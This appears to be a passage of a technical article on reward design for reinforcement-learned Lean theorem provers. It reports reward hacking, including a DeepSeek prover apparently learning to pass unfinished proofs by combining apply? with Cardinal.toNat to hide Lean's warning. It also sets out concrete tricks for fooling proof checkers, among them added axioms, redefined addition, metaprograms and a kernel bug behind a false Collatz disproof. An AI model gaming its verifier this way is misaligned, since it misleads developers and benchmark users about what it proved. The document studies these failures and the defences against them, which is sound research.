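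A model could satisfy the consistency reward by planning trivial lemmas, or by stating its planned lemmas without using them. Doing so would gain it little in the long run, because the extra reward applies only early in training and the main reward still requires a complete proof.

Rewards for solved subgoals are easier to exploit. *Bourbaki* (2025) lets the model set some of its own goals by stating conjectures inside a proof, and solving a goal earns a reward of 1. This makes rewards more frequent, but the original theorem need not depend on the conjectures. Without safeguards, a model could collect rewards by repeatedly proving 1 = 1.

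Ren and colleagues found a safer use for subgoals by turning each planned lemma into a separate training theorem, in one version with the earlier lemmas as assumptions and in another without them. The model gets credit for proving the lemma but no partial credit for the original theorem. When a small prover had proved all the lemmas in a plan, the researchers combined those proofs into a complete proof of the original theorem. This gave them hundreds of examples from theorems that the small prover could not prove directly.

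In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), a learned model predicts the verdict for more than half of the proofs during training, and Lean checks the other 43 percent or so. After one pass through the training data, an 8-billion-parameter prover trained this way solved 62.2 percent of miniF2F problems on the first attempt, compared with 62.4 percent when Lean checked every proof under a 60-second limit. With a 13-second limit, checking every proof with Lean took as long per batch as using the predictions, but the result fell to 59.8 percent.

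An invalid proof earns full reward whenever the predictor approves it, so if the predictor consistently misses some kind of error, training will steer the prover toward proofs with that error. This would waste training, but Lean still checks the final proofs, so no false theorem would be accepted.

### Preferences among accepted proofs

Other rewards rank only proofs that Lean has accepted, so a rejected proof can't receive one. These rewards can still lead a model to write unwanted proofs.

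A plain binary reward gives every passing proof the same score. In *Leanabell-Prover*, an earlier project at Kuaishou, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed that Lean often warns about unnecessary steps. They ignored the warnings as long as the proof passed, so the model was not penalized for padding.

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) presents a model trained instead to shorten a given proof while keeping it valid. Before the model starts, a standard Lean tool flags and removes tactics that leave the proof state unchanged. This removes the simplest padding, but it would not catch the nine useless substitutions in the Olympiad attempt, because each adds a new fact to the state.

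Rewarding brevity alone can also favor proofs that are slow to compile. *Lean Refactor* (2026) compares two proofs of the same competition problem, which involves finding the difference between two unknown whole numbers. The shorter proof has Lean try every value up to 525 for one of the unknowns and run slow tactics on hundreds of cases. The longer one spells out the arithmetic in more than 130 lines and compiles over 20 times faster.

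AlphaProof's reward of −1 per tactic is a length penalty of this sort. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) extends the idea to Tamarin, a tool for analyzing security protocols. The reward for a step is −(1 + βb + αt + τh), where β, α and τ are weights, b measures the growth in the number of available next steps, t is the time the step takes, and h is a fixed penalty for a step that succeeds only after a first timeout. Such penalties are safe only if abandoning a proof earns less total reward than finishing it. Otherwise, the prover can maximize its reward by giving up at once.

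A time limit also favors quick proofs. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results because too many correct proofs went unrewarded, but 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suggest that the tighter limit steers the model toward concise proofs, which are less prone to error.

Ji and colleagues tried three bonuses for accepted proofs. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, the model solved 69.2 percent of problems with a bonus based on the number of tactics, 68.0 percent with one based on how powerful the tactics are, and 67.2 percent with one based on how many goals each tactic closes. Rewarding only success or failure gave 68.4 percent, so no bonus changed the result by more than three problems.

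The formulas also show how easily such bonuses go wrong. Ji and colleagues regard fewer tactics as better, but the printed formula adds the tactic count to the reward with a positive weight, which would favor longer proofs. The bonus for closing goals is 1 − (goals after / goals before), with negative values set to 0. Because of this cutoff, a model with one open goal can add a trivial second goal without penalty, then close it and earn a bonus of 0.5 for returning the proof to where it started. Ng, Harada and Russell's condition rules out this kind of loop.

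### Rewards for rare proofs

A prover that always writes the same kind of proof does badly on problems that need a different one. As the first section showed, GRPO gives a large advantage to a single success in a group, but when several proofs succeed, they all get the same advantage, and in practice the proofs the model was already more likely to write benefit more. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem but worse with several hundred.

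Their remedy lowers the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (group size − rank) / group size.

A correct proof gets 0.75 if it is the most likely in its group (rank 0) and 0.99 if it is the least likely in a group of 32 (rank 31). Incorrect proofs get 0 whatever their rank. He and colleagues also skip groups in which all proofs succeed or all fail, so novelty alone never causes an update.

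During one pass over 9,600 training theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the version with the new reward solved 8,023. A run without the new reward that made two updates per batch instead of one solved nearly as many, 8,008, but took longer. Both this run and the one with the new reward also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which by itself helped little. On miniF2F with 128 attempts, a larger run that combined the new reward with two updates per batch solved 50.6 percent, close to the 51.2 percent solved by DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned prover.

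The formula measures how unusual a proof's text is, not how original its argument is. A model could get up to a third more reward by writing a familiar proof with odd variable names or a harmless extra step. Counting distinct proofs, as He and colleagues did to track diversity, would not reveal this.

### Rewards for posing useful theorems

When a theorem is too hard for a model to prove, the model can still get rewards by proving easier theorems that lead toward it. In self-play, one model, the conjecturer, poses theorems and another, the solver, tries to prove them. AlphaProof's test-time training is similar, but the model that writes variants of the hard theorem does not learn. Training the conjecturer requires a reward for good theorems, but Lean can determine only whether the solver proved them.

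The usual choice is to reward theorems that are hard but not impossible for the solver. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give a theorem a score of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed. A theorem with no successes gets 0, as do the easiest 30 percent of each batch. The highest score, 0.875, goes to a theorem that the solver proves only once.

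Over a long run, the conjecturer learned to exploit this. More than 80 percent of its theorems ended in a chain of alternatives ("A or B or C"), compared with under 10 percent of the original problems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems were hard enough to score well, and the solver proved many of them, but they did little to help it solve the problems Bailey and colleagues cared about.

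They therefore multiplied the reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which rates how closely a theorem relates to an unsolved target problem and how simply it is stated. With the guide, the theorems kept a normal length and form. According to a fitted curve, the share of 3,323 target problems solved was heading toward 67.1 percent, compared with 65.5 percent without the guide and about 60 percent for reinforcement learning without self-play. The guide's 1.6-point gain is modest, given that Bailey and colleagues advise caution about gaps below 1.1 points. After 6.3 million attempted proofs, their 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover does with four attempts at each.

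The guide is a language model acting as judge, so the conjecturer could in principle learn to get high scores with neat, relevant-looking theorems that don't help the solver improve. Bailey and colleagues looked through generated theorems for flaws and instructed the guide to mark those down, but this catches only the flaws that people notice. Instead of using a judge, *CompassPlay* (2026) compares how training on a new theorem would change the solver's parameters with how training on a verified proof of a related theorem would change them. It rewards the conjecturer when the two changes point in the same direction.

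The solver in these systems earns credit only for proofs that Lean accepts, whichever reward the conjecturer gets. Bailey and colleagues give 0 even to accepted proofs if they use the tactic `try`, because their solver often got stuck in endless loops with it.

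## DeepSeek-Prover-V2: a prover rewarded for unfinished proofs

Every reward described so far depends on training code that correctly detects whether Lean has accepted a complete proof. In 2025, DeepSeek's code counted one kind of unfinished proof as complete, and one of its models wrote such proofs often enough to inflate the model's benchmark score. The error was not in Lean's kernel, because Lean never sent it these proofs.

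### Thirteen extra problems

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025 in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model can write a Lean proof directly or reason in ordinary language first. Ren and colleagues tested both on PutnamBench, which then had 658 problems, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each. They reported these numbers of solved problems:

| Model | Direct proof | Reasoning first |
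|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23 | 11 |
| 671 billion parameters | 16 | 49 |

Solving the 49 problems set a record by a wide margin. Reasoning before writing a proof tripled the large model's score. Oddly, it halved the small model's score, and the small model beat the large one when neither reasoned first.

The small model solved 13 problems that the large one did not, which brought the total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that turns a cardinal number (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number, and suggested that this helped it with problems about finite sizes.

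The paper's appendix included two of these proofs, for problems from the 2005 and 2007 Putnam competitions. A day after the release, a reader pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, that both used the tactic `apply?` and otherwise proved nothing of substance.

The `apply?` command helps people write proofs by searching the library for theorems that fit the current goal and listing them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` closes it with the same placeholder as `sorry`, so the user doesn't get an extra error message about an unsolved goal. The user then replaces the command with one of the suggestions, because a proof that still relies on the placeholder is unfinished.

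### How Lean lost the error message

An unfinished `apply?` normally triggers the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", even in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. The small model's proofs triggered no such warning. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause. A three-line "proof" of a contradiction is enough to reproduce it:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
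  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 processes it as follows:

1. The second line mentions a type of types. To avoid paradoxes, Lean sorts types into numbered levels called universes. The underscore leaves the level open, so Lean adds a variable for it. The statement `False` has no such variable, which makes the theorem invalid.
2. `apply?` finds nothing that proves `False`, prints its suggestions and closes the goal with a placeholder marked as synthetic. This mark is meant for placeholders that Lean inserts after an error so that it can continue with the rest of the file. Any code that creates one should report an error first, but `apply?` does not.
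3. Lean notices the stray universe variable and raises an error. The error message contains the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages, on the assumption that the user has already seen the original error.
4. The hidden error still stops Lean from processing the theorem any further. Lean doesn't send the proof to the kernel or add `f` to its environment, the record of everything declared so far. It also never reaches the step that would warn about `sorry`.
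5. Lean moves on to the rest of the file and finishes without an error or a warning.

With an ordinary `sorry` in place of `apply?`, the universe error appears, because that placeholder is not synthetic.

In the Putnam proofs, `Cardinal.toNat` has the same effect as `Type _`. Cardinal numbers belong to a universe, so rewriting a natural number n as `Cardinal.toNat n` introduces a universe variable. The rewrite has no mathematical purpose, but it keeps Lean from reporting the error.

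Huajian Xin, a co-author who had led work on the previous DeepSeek prover, said in the forum thread that its checking code relied on Lean's messages. Xin expected the new prover's code to do the same. Such code accepts a file as a complete proof if Lean reports no errors and no `sorry` warning, so it would give these proofs a reward of 1. The consistency reward described earlier would not have prevented this, since an unfinished proof can contain every planned lemma.

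Several more careful checks would have failed too. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the common ones. Their results on such a proof in Lean 4.9.0 were:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's display in the code editor | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build`, the standard way to compile a project | Success |
| lean4checker, which runs compiled theorems through the kernel again | Success |
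| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown theorem |
| An autograder for student homework | Failure: theorem not found |

lean4checker is normally the strictest of the common checks. Here it reported no problem because the theorem was missing from the compiled file, so there was nothing to check. `#print axioms` would have exposed the proof by accident. It didn't find `sorryAx`, but it couldn't find the theorem either.

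### A user interface bug

In Zhu's thread, Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a user interface bug. A soundness bug is an error in the kernel or its logic that lets Lean accept a false statement as proved, but here the kernel had accepted nothing. If the next theorem in the file uses `f`, Lean reports an unknown identifier, so nobody could use the false result in another proof.

Morrison added that anyone who grades proofs automatically should verify that the theorem is in the environment. A file could, for example, redefine `theorem` as a command that does nothing, and every false theorem after that would pass without an error.

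The AI researcher Jason Rute at first called the problem a soundness bug but withdrew the term after others objected. He still considered the case serious, because few people had expected ordinary tactics to get past so many standard checks at once. The two positions are compatible because the bug posed no danger to mathematicians who build on one another's theorems, but it made Lean's messages wrong, and DeepSeek's reward depended on those messages.

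Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the problem. It checks for stray universe variables later and recovers from more errors, so it adds the theorem to the environment and prints the `sorry` warning. Zhu then found a variant with a different kind of definition that still worked in the current version. The developers fixed it within days, in a release candidate for version 4.20.0.

Upgrading the library causes problems for AI developers, because a prover learns the names and conventions of one version. When a forum member ran DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because theorems had been renamed. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* cites a similar measurement for another prover, whose miniF2F score fell from 90 to 80 percent between the library versions for Lean 4.9 and 4.19.

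### Did the reward teach the trick?

The small model wrote unfinished proofs that DeepSeek counted as correct. Zhu reproduced the clean report for the 2005 problem in Lean 4.9.0. The 2007 proof was harder to test because its printed version had faulty indentation.

It is a plausible inference that training taught the model to write such proofs. Xin had seen no `apply?` in the previous prover's output, and DeepSeek tested both provers in the same environment. The combination with `Cardinal.toNat` also supports the inference. Picking up `apply?` from examples would not explain the added cardinals, but training on accepted proofs would, because the cardinals suppress the warning. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) says only that the small model "might have learned" to exploit the tactic.

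One objection is that `apply?` appears in just one of the 439 published miniF2F proofs. A model that had fully learned to close any goal with `apply?` should use it everywhere. Forum members suggested that training had not gone on long enough for that. Problem difficulty may also matter, since PutnamBench is much harder than miniF2F. Only DeepSeek's training records could show whether `apply?` became more common during training.

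If the model did learn the trick from Lean's verdicts, GRPO may not be responsible, because the suspicious scores come from the small model's direct mode. Ren and colleagues trained that mode on proofs collected through expert iteration and used GRPO to improve the reasoning mode. An unfinished proof that passed the check during expert iteration would have entered the training data as a correct example.

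The single bad miniF2F proof suggests that this happened. The problem is to show that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The usual proof applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. DeepSeek's version uses `apply?` in place of a proof of that inequality, which is the only hard part.

When DeepSeek later removed this proof, its count of solved problems in that category fell from 18 to 17. The proof more likely came from the 7-billion-parameter prover than from the large model, although forum members inferred the opposite because the results were listed under the large model's name. According to Ren and colleagues, the results in that column came from the curriculum stage, in which the smaller prover worked through planned lemmas. The large model contributed only two further solutions, both in another category. Successful proofs from the curriculum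 stage went into the training data.

### What DeepSeek corrected

InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, as saying that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". His description was true of the two printed proofs but not of the large model's 49 proofs.

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked all 49 proofs with SafeVerify, a tool that compares a compiled proof with a trusted statement, and reported in June 2025 that they all passed. Two of the formal statements turned out to be much easier than the original problems. Correcting them reduced the total to 47 of 657, the figure that *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper on a competing prover, uses for comparison.

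DeepSeek revised its paper that summer. According to the forum thread, the new version acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and says the large model's outputs show no such behavior. The large model's main miniF2F result, 88.9 percent, did not change, because the bad proof was in the validation set, not the test set. Users who rechecked the other 438 published proofs found them complete. One needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory to check and had looked like a second failure on machines with less memory.

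### An audit of every accepted proof

In August 2026 Bodla Krishna Vamshi and Haizhao Yang of the University of Maryland found that the small model still produced unfinished proofs that passed as complete. Their paper, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compares two ways of using the model on 659 PutnamBench problems. The model writes whole proofs independently in plain sampling. In the tree search, it first proposes intermediate steps in English, then writes proofs that follow them. Steps that lead to accepted proofs get a higher score, and the search explores them further. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

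Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`. If a discarded proof contained `apply?` or a similar construction, they also removed that part and confirmed that the rest no longer compiled.

| Method and attempts per problem | Problems counted as solved | Removed by audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
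| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of attempts in plain sampling seemed to add five solved problems. It really added one.

Tree search, which explores nearby steps when a proof is accepted, produced more than twice as many unfinished proofs as plain sampling. Vamshi and Yang explicitly decline to blame the search, and suggest only that it could increase the number of such proofs from a model that already writes them. Their figures for 128 attempts support this caution. Unfinished proofs made up 43 percent of the successes in tree search and 44 percent in plain sampling, so the search found more proofs of both kinds. With 32 attempts the shares were 41 and 31 percent, but these are small numbers from single runs.

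The same audit found no unfinished proofs among the successes of two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a small Kimina model. It also found none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or on two sets of physics problems. The model occasionally used `apply?` there, but those attempts failed to compile. Vamshi and Yang suspect that it lacked the knowledge of formal physics needed to write the surrounding code correctly.

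They describe their finding as the old Lean 4.9.0 bug persisting in 4.15.0, the version they used. The evidence points to a simpler failure. The original bug kept the theorem out of the environment, so `#print axioms` could not find it, but in the audit the command found each theorem and listed `sorryAx` among its axioms. One printed example, an attempt at a 1997 problem, tries several tactics in turn and falls back on `apply?`, without using cardinals.

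Morrison's test had also shown that Lean 4.15.0 prints the `sorry` warning for proofs that use `apply?`. Vamshi and Yang write that the proofs passed a scan of the source code for `sorry`. But `sorry` never appears in the source of a proof that uses `apply?`, so their code probably missed a warning that Lean had given.

### Making training pipelines more robust

The most direct remedy is a stricter checker. In May 2025 Rute proposed building one that would check a theorem's statement and axioms as well as its proof, much as Comparator now does, and a faster version for everyday use. Training would use the fast version, and the strict one would be run occasionally to look for flaws. Researchers would also have to run the strict one before publishing results.

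SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, argued in a reply to Rute that training itself should use the safest checker available, because finding a flaw later can waste a lot of computation. The extra computation for strict checking may be manageable, since only proofs that pass the fast check need the strict one, and on hard theorems few do. If the strict check runs only occasionally, the model can learn to exploit a loophole over many updates before anyone notices.

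A strict checker can exclude useful proofs. Eleven of the Kimina prover's published miniF2F solutions use `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code. These proofs may well be correct, but accepting them means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

Narrower fixes are easier to get around. Kripner and colleagues ban `apply?` by default in their software, which closes this loophole but also rejects the rare proofs in which the search succeeds. The ban would not have stopped the 12 incorrect proofs that passed through a different gap in Lean REPL, described earlier. Another forum member suggested a Lean setting that forbids new axioms. The Lean expert Mario Carneiro replied that a model could learn to turn the setting off, since it would be part of the file the model writes.

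Other proposals assume that every checker has flaws and try to detect when a model has found one. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, suggested adding false statements to the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it is broken. A related test includes both a statement and its negation, since a sound checker should never accept proofs of both. In Lean 4.9.0, `apply?` combined with a cardinal could have "proved" any of these statements.

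A canary catches a model only if the model tries to exploit the checker on it. Rute doubted that a language model would seriously attempt an obviously false theorem, although it might attempt one whose falsehood is hard to see. GasStationManager added that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select for models that exploit the checker only on other problems.

A second checker could also read the proofs without contributing to the reward. GasStationManager tried this with two language models that had no access to Lean, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified `apply?` as the flaw in the bad miniF2F proof, though o3 also listed several errors that did not exist. Both also rejected a correct proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they couldn't follow its tactics.

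Such a reader raises so many false alarms that it is more useful for choosing which proofs a person should inspect than for deciding which ones count. Keeping it out of the reward also matters, because a prover trained on its approval could learn to write proofs that merely look convincing. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly use the reader's results to choose between models.

Fixing the checker also does not correct a model that has already learned from the checker's errors. DeepSeek's small model still wrote `apply?` in the 2026 audit, which used a version of Lean without the original bug. The thorough solution is to return to a copy of the model from before the first false proof and repeat the training, which means discarding all the training done since.

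Continuing training with a corrected checker takes less compute but may leave the habit in place. On the hardest theorems, where the trick is most useful, all attempts in a group usually fail, so GRPO would do little to discourage it. Basic expert iteration would not discourage it either, and developers who use that method would also have to find and remove the false proofs in their existing training data.

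## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: attacks on the checker itself

On July 25, 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An AI had helped to write it. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of a second, independently written kernel wrongly accepted it. In the DeepSeek case the kernel never received the unfinished proofs, but here it checked an invalid proof and approved it.

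Kernel bugs are rare, and an attacker has easier ways to write a deceptive file. Lean users have built checks against most of these methods, and the strictest check leaves few targets besides the kernel.

### Tricks that do not touch the kernel

The simplest trick is to add an axiom. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried this and five other tricks, each in a very short file that Lean 4.34.1 built successfully. Running the compiled proofs through the kernel a second time (a replay) does not catch the added axiom, but `#print axioms` does.

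For calculations that would be slow in the kernel, a proof can use `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and records the answer as an axiom. This is safe only if the code computes the same answer as the definition. Many Lean functions have two versions, a logical definition for proofs and faster code for execution. If the two disagree, Lean can accept proofs of both answers, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

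Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes such a mismatch, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. For a one-byte slice of a text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. This mismatch made possible a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean 4.33.1 displayed with the usual check marks. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Someone can also create a mismatch deliberately, by writing a file that attaches its own compiled code to a definition.

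`#print axioms` shows that such a proof depends on `native_decide`. According to Lean's manual, each calculation has had its own axiom since version 4.29, while earlier versions used one axiom for all calculations. Developers who want to allow the tactic must therefore allow a family of axiom names. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, explains how to do this with a name pattern but advises against it for untrusted code, because a file could give a malicious axiom a matching name.

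An attacker can also change the meaning of the notation. Lean interprets `+` by looking up which addition belongs to the numbers involved, and a file can register a new one. Sonny registered an addition that adds 1 too many, which makes "2 + 2 = 5" true. The build succeeds and the axiom listing is empty. Replays through Lean's kernel and through nanoda, the second kernel in the Collatz case, also succeed. Both kernels are right to accept the proof, because they check the elaborated statement, which is true of the new addition. To catch the trick, a checker has to compare the statement with a trusted version.

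SafeVerify, the tool that accepted the large DeepSeek model's Putnam proofs, makes this comparison. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled files, a trusted one with the statements and a submitted one with the proofs. It replays both through the kernel, then checks that each trusted theorem appears in the submission with the same name and elaborated statement. It also compares definitions and rejects any axiom beyond the three standard ones. The axiom rule excludes `native_decide`, although a separate tool can replace some uses of it with explicit proofs.

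Metaprograms are harder to control because they run inside Lean and can alter Lean's own data, including the data that the kernel reads. One of Sonny's files uses a debugging option to skip the kernel check and then "proves" `False`. The build and the axiom listing show nothing unusual, but a replay rejects the file. Arthur Adjedj proposed that metaprograms should be able to add theorems only through a function that calls the kernel first (Adjedj and Ullrich, 2023). Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, replied that running metaprograms in the same process as the rest of Lean is inherently a problem for absolute soundness.

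In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) used a metaprogram to give Lean's kernel a malformed number, a negative machine value labeled as a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic assumes well-formed input, so it evaluated the number as neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it. Hanson derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, and the axiom listing showed a single standard axiom. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof because they load Lean's compiled files, which can store the malformed number intact.

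SafeVerify's developer fixed this case within six hours. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, replied that the malformed number was incidental. He expected other attacks of the same kind, because any checker that loads a compiled file copies an attacker's data straight into its own memory. Comparator avoids the problem by converting the proof to text first. The conversion turned the malformed number into an ordinary positive one, and the proof no longer passed.

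The table summarizes which checks catch each trick.

| Trick | Build | Axiom listing | Replay | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added axiom | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `native_decide` with faulty compiled code | Missed | Caught | Cannot check the calculation | Caught | Caught |
| Redefined addition | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Kernel check switched off | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
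| Malformed number | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed until January 2026 | Caught |
| Code that alters other files during the build | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Blocked by sandbox |

### How Comparator works

Lean FRO developed Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The person who wants a proof writes a trusted file, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof:

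```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := sorry
```

The prover submits a second file, the solution, with the same theorem and a real proof. A settings file lists the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. Reservoir's *Comparator* gives the procedure:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. The build can read any file but can write to little besides the project's build folder.
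2. In a second sandbox, which has no write access to that folder, it exports the compiled challenge as text. The text contains every declaration in Lean's core language.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any metaprograms in the solution run during this build and at no other point.
4. It compares the two exports. Each theorem's statement must match, and so must every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Basic definitions that the kernel treats specially must match too.
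5. It checks that the proofs depend only on permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user has turned on the option, through nanoda.

The redefined addition fails at step 4, and the added axiom fails at step 5. Switching off the kernel check during the build also fails, because step 6 runs the kernel again in a process that the solution's code cannot reach.

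This procedure assumes that the challenge and the libraries it imports are trustworthy and that the sandbox is secure. It also assumes that the user has not already built the solution outside the sandbox, since the solution's code could then have rewritten the challenge. Finally, the kernel must be correct, or at least one of the two kernels if nanoda is on.

Comparator also cannot check whether an answer is useful. Some problems require a value or a yes-or-no answer as well as a proof, so the challenge leaves a definition open for the solution to fill in. If the challenge requires a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false", the solution can give the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation therefore calls for an additional verifier, possibly a person, whenever a solution fills in a definition. In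 a training environment without that verifier, a model could earn full reward by submitting the question as its answer.

### The missing check behind the Collatz proof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

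A genuine disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have to show that some positive integer never reaches 1. Kumar's disproof relied on a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of `False`, so the same bug could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type given by a list of ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. The type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. To process such a tree, the kernel creates an auxiliary type, in effect a special version of "list" for trees, and checks that instead.

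Some types have a phantom parameter, which their contents never use. For example, a list type might also take a color that none of its entries depend on. When the kernel created the auxiliary type for such a list, it dropped the color because nothing in the new type referred to it, so it never checked the expression in the color's position. An attacker could put an expression of the wrong type there and use it to derive `False`.

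Ordinary Lean source code cannot trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the same position and rejects the expression, but a metaprogram can bypass that check by sending the type's definition directly to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura considers this misguided, because an attacker can also write compiled files by hand or modify Lean's memory. The elaborator is untrusted by design, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

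On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. According to Lean's release notes, the exploit worked even through Comparator, whose sandbox and comparison of statements offer no protection if the kernel itself accepts a bad proof.

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, should have been the safeguard, because it checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped. But it had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a structured value, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of the structure, and nanoda did not verify this name. Kumar's proof put a faulty projection in the position that Lean's kernel skipped, and the older version of nanoda accepted it.

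Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to find the bug had just become available.

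Public bug reports are a particular problem for reinforcement learning because provers like DeepSeek's are often tied to an old version of Lean. Later bug reports could, in principle, give a model a list of holes in the checker that scores it. Developers can reduce this risk by backporting kernel fixes or by using a current external kernel, if it can read files exported from the older version.

### The search for further bugs

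Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in one week, and the Collatz bug was the second. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first bug also let a metaprogram get any theorem accepted, but only if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already has more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted, and the bug did not affect Comparator.

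After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean FRO search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six changes. All of them required metaprogramming, and nanoda caught every one. A second postmortem, dated August 24, followed a wider hunt for kernel bugs.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over many years before a short spike in 2026, when they found bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. He attributes the spike to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs. The spike is therefore better evidence of a harder search than of a decline in Lean's reliability.

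Rocq, whose logic is similar to Lean's, has also had soundness bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), the original creator of Isabelle, attributes several of them to the kernel's support for pattern matching in recursive functions. He sees a common cause in the design of Lean and Rocq, which build complicated features such as inductive types into their kernels, so a mistake in one of these features can make the whole system inconsistent. Isabelle and the related systems HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few simple principles and derive the same features outside the kernel. This takes much more work, but a programming mistake in that code cannot produce a false theorem.

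People have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. Paulson says it has had more than HOL Light and HOL4 but far fewer than "certain other systems". For anyone who cares mainly about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, or else Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to create.

De Moura and Breitner both place the Collatz bug in the kernel's code and see no flaw in Lean's logic. Breitner calls the bookkeeping for nested types hairy, which is consistent with Paulson's complaint that a kernel should not contain so much complicated code. Lean's developers have since begun to simplify its logic so that kernels are easier to write and check.

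A small kernel does not protect against mistakes elsewhere in a proof assistant. *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1* (Makarius, 2026) reports that Isabelle's December 2025 release accepted `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, in `isabelle build`, the command that compiles a whole project. The command normally rejects `sorry`, but a default setting made Isabelle treat the build as an interactive session, where placeholders are allowed. The developers replaced the release in January. Until then, a training program that relied on a successful build would have given full reward for a proof containing only `sorry`, even though Isabelle's kernel had no bug.

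### When two kernels fail together

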